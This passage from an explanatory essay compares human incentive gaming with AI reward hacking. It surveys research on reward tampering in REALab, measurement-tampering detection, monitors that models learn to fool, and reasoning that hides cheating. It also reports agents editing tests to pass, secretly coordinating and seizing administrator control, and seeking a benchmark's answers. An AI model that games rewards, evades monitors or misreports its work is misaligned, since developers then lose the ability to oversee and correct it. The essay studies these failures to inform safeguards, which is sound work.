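The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Suppose instead of pressing a button, the agent can persuade the supervisor that manipulation is good. Ratings of manipulation then rise by 20 and ratings of work stay the same. Questions about manipulation now receive an average rating of 10 and questions about work receive an average of 5, so the agent learns to manipulate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption.

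### A score made of blocks

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, but collecting it ends the run, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. REALab stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can pick up and move. Depending on which block it moves, the agent corrupts either a single reading or every reading from then on.

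The researchers counted a run as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Runs with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
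| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so. The better version of decoupled approval matched that rate and scored nearly as many points.

The detector failed even though it had caught every run with tampering when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent it had not seen before. An agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to tamper more gradually and escaped detection in 46% of runs. This agent's overall tampering rate of 84% is not reliably worse than the 78% for ordinary agents, because the rate for ordinary agents varied by about 20% between training runs.

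REALab tested approval under favourable conditions. The ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true score, so they were far more consistent than a person's would be. The researchers also trained most agents only twice.

### Rewarding steps for their expected merit

Training on approval alone produced most of the improvement in REALab. An agent trained this way tries only to get a good rating for its next action, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. It still tampered when collecting apples happened to bring it next to a block.

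Approval therefore discourages schemes that take several steps, but not tampering that takes one. How much this helps depends on how much an agent can do in a single step. Kumar and colleagues note that one high-level action, such as an instruction to another program, can start a long series of smaller ones.

Google DeepMind researchers developed this approach further in 2025 with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, so a high score at the end does not reinforce the steps that led to it. The supervisor looks ahead and rewards each step for the good it is likely to do. The equivalent in the carbon market would be to pay a chemical plant for installing an incinerator rather than for every tonne of gas it burns.

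The main drawback is that the agent depends on the supervisor's foresight. If an unusual step would lead to an excellent result but the supervisor can't see why, the agent gets no credit for it. Ordinary training could discover such a step by trial and error. Uesato and colleagues assume in their theory that the supervisor understands the task well enough to rate actions accurately, which is least likely on the difficult tasks where developers most want help from AI. A person or another model also has to rate a large number of steps.

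### Several sensors, one trick

An independent check on an AI system has to measure the same outcome without being fooled by the same trick. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying this problem. In each, several measurements indicate whether something good happened, and sometimes they all wrongly indicate that it did.

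The simplest set consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault holding a diamond. One check measures the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, another measures the hardness of the hardest object, and a third looks for a diamond in the vault's list of contents. A robber who leaves a very hard rock behind fools only the hardness check. To fool all three, the robber needs either a separate trick for each or one trick that works on all of them, such as replacing the whole vault with a fake.

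Using several checks helps partly because tampering that fools only some of them leaves evidence. If two checks indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something odd has probably happened. One method trains a detector on these disagreements, then uses it to look for the same signs in cases where all the checks agree. If a single action always fooled every check at once, there would be no disagreements to learn from. The soil sensors that responded equally to drying had the same problem.

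The other three sets cover:

- stories in which an AI system has to make a profit and may plan to deceive the auditor
- edited texts whose features can have more than one cause
- computer programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

The developer knows the truth only for a set of simple examples without tampering. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random real success above a random fake one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

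Several methods clearly beat simple alternatives on the diamond programs. The paper's summary table lists four of them as close to a detector trained on the true answers, but according to its results section, none came close. On the stories and the edited texts, the method that learns from disagreements did best, though it was still far from perfect. On the computer programs, no method did much better than the simple alternatives.

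The failure on computer programs is the most relevant to current AI systems, because developers often train them with software tests. It may partly reflect the small models available in 2023, which could barely predict the test results. The set of programs also contained no traces of failed tampering. The researchers created the fake successes in all four sets, so none came from an AI system that had learned to avoid detection.

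A model can learn to fool an AI judge that checks its work for cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems while another AI model judged whether it was cheating. In three training runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned to fool it. The researchers then showed the same answers to three other judges that had played no part in the training, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. Adding more judges of the same kind would therefore have provided much less protection than one might expect from their number.

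A more independent check might look at something the model controls less than its explanations. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a model's written reasoning at different points and tests whether the model can already get full marks. A model taking a shortcut needs very little of the reasoning, while one solving the problem needs most of it. In mathematics, the method detected cheating over 65% better than the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, and in coding it did over 30% better. A model trained against this check might still learn to get around it.

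### Penalising what the monitor catches

Monitors can be very useful when developers use them only to watch a model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe how OpenAI used an older model to read the written reasoning of a more advanced one during training. The older model caught 95% of instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 60% when it saw only the advanced model's actions and answers.

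Baker and colleagues then trained another model and rewarded it only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It cheated less and solved more problems honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the cheating had almost stopped. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) gives the same warning in its title.

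The harm appeared only with further training. Early on, the penalised model solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the penalty, and cheated no more often. Later it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning about which files to check, and then changed a test so that it would pass. Baker and colleagues could see this because they had deliberately left open a simple cheat that software could detect. Developers may have no way to detect cheating like this on other tasks, so the researchers suggest it may be safer to leave a model's written reasoning out of the reward.

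Wong and colleagues show why an imperfect monitor can still work in principle. In their programming task, an answer earned 0.5 points if the program ran and another 3 if it passed the tests. The model could also cheat by replacing the tests. Suppose a monitor takes away 3 points whenever it flags an answer, and is right 90% of the time. A cheat then earns on average

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, so it earns

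0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more than cheating when the monitor is right 90% of the time. With a monitor that is right only 70% of the time, a cheat would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. Task difficulty also matters. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, they would earn 0.8 even with the 90% monitor, no more than cheating. This fits the researchers' finding that, without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones.

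The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by flipping correct verdicts at random. Even the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least that accurate before training. Real monitors make the same mistakes repeatedly, and the model learned to produce the kinds of cheats they missed. Random re-checks of a factory are harder to game than an inspector who always skips the same room, for the same reason.

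Weak penalties did not stop the cheating, and strong ones increased the incentive to fool the monitor. Under the harshest penalty, 40% of training runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. The researchers also tried removing flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. With monitors that read the model's internal activity, this stopped the model from learning to disguise that activity, but the model still found cheats that the monitor had never detected.

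In a simulated medical chat, the model had learned to agree with patients who suggested the wrong diagnosis. A better design, with a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions, reduced this agreement to the level of a model that had never earned points for it. All these results come from one model with about four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

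### Why training differs from deterrence

A fine can deter someone who has never cheated, because people can imagine getting caught. But training penalties act on what the model has already tried, and they make a kind of cheating less likely only if the monitor catches it.

Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of attempts, cheats crudely in 9% and cheats subtly in 1%. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and cheats always succeed. The monitor catches 90% of the crude cheats and 10% of the subtle ones. Each new version of the model has the same mix of honest work, crude cheating and subtle cheating as the previous version's successful attempts that got past the monitor.

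After one round with the penalty, total cheating falls from 10% to about 6%, but subtle cheats rise from 1% to 3%. Over the next three rounds, subtle cheats rise to 9%, 23% and 47%. By then the monitor catches only about 10% of all cheating, down from 82% at the start.

People also learn from what they get away with, as the Chilean fish vendors did when they were inspected often and worked out how to avoid fines. But they learn more slowly, and each vendor has only a few inspections to learn from.

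Developers can use a monitor to find loopholes and close them instead of penalising the model. Baker and colleagues did this during OpenAI's training run, and both widespread cheats quickly disappeared. They warn that this could still favour hidden cheating, because developers close only the loopholes the monitor finds, but they had seen no evidence of that effect.

### Where the comparison misleads

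AI models make far more attempts in training than people do at work, which is one reason to doubt that lessons from human cases apply to them. Each of Wong and colleagues' longer training runs produced about 102,400 answers. If a model stumbled on a shortcut only once in 10,000 attempts, it would still find it about ten times in a run. A rancher has only one growing season a year. A safeguard that is hard to beat by accident may therefore work for people but not for AI systems.

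AI agents can also coordinate without the difficulties human conspirators face. According to Rogero, the OpenAI agents that later attacked Hugging Face had exploited one of OpenAI's internal software systems for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed their access and continued the training, and within days they found a new way to communicate through the same system. In Colorado, an accomplice told the government, but agents that are copies of one model may all have learned the same habit, so a developer shouldn't count on one of them to report the others.

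Some models can work out that they are in a test. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safeguard may look more effective than it will be in ordinary use. Drivers are also more careful while an insurer monitors them, but the insurer can check its scores against accident claims. AI developers often have no equally independent record of what a model did later.

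A model also has no savings to lose and can't go to prison, so fines and prison sentences can't deter it. A training penalty only lowers its reward. Legal penalties can apply only to the developer, who may profit from a model that scores well. In that respect, the developer resembles the carbon project that hires its own auditor.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. This remedy has worked for AI, though it would be absurd for electricity theft. Rogero explains that the model then learns to cheat while following instructions rather than while breaking them. In Anthropic's experiments, this prevented cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour better than other methods did. Nobody fully understands why it works, and later research has found gaps in it.

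### Where the comparison helps

The incentives are similar enough for human cases to suggest what can go wrong with AI rewards. Displacement, for example, occurred when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that agents used to find answers online, and the agents tried other commands that did the same thing. The REALab detector also failed as some human safeguards have, because its accuracy before anyone had a reason to fool it was a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. A developer who knew the human cases would have reason to test for both problems.

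AI developers also have an advantage over a utility or an insurer, because they can correct a faulty test and run every agent again. Nobody can replay the winter of 2017 with working rain gauges. *Omokage* (2026) reports a case from a study of agents that write fast programs for graphics chips. In one task, which was to find the shortest routes through a network, the test networks had so many links of zero length that every shortest route had length zero. Four models exploited this, and their programs seemed to run 24 to 78 times faster than should have been possible. A second task had a similar flaw. After the researchers changed the test data for both tasks and ran all the agents again, only one program still seemed faster than should have been possible.

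Complete records also make gaming easier to study. With Ghosh's signed records, anyone can recalculate a reward later and see which command earned it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied methods from criminology to 44 model versions and published all the transcripts. Researchers will never have a record like that for people who tamper with meters, because most of them are never caught.

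Finally, developers can retrain a model that has learned to hide its cheating. For *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained a model to cheat on programming tests and conceal it in its written reasoning, until a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheats. One kind of further training raised this to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of answers that weren't cheating. The researchers' full method produced a more useful monitor and raised the share of problems the model really solved from 11.2% to 48.6%. However, they knew about the cheating from the start and had hidden tests to measure it, while a developer would have to discover the cheating before retraining could fix it.
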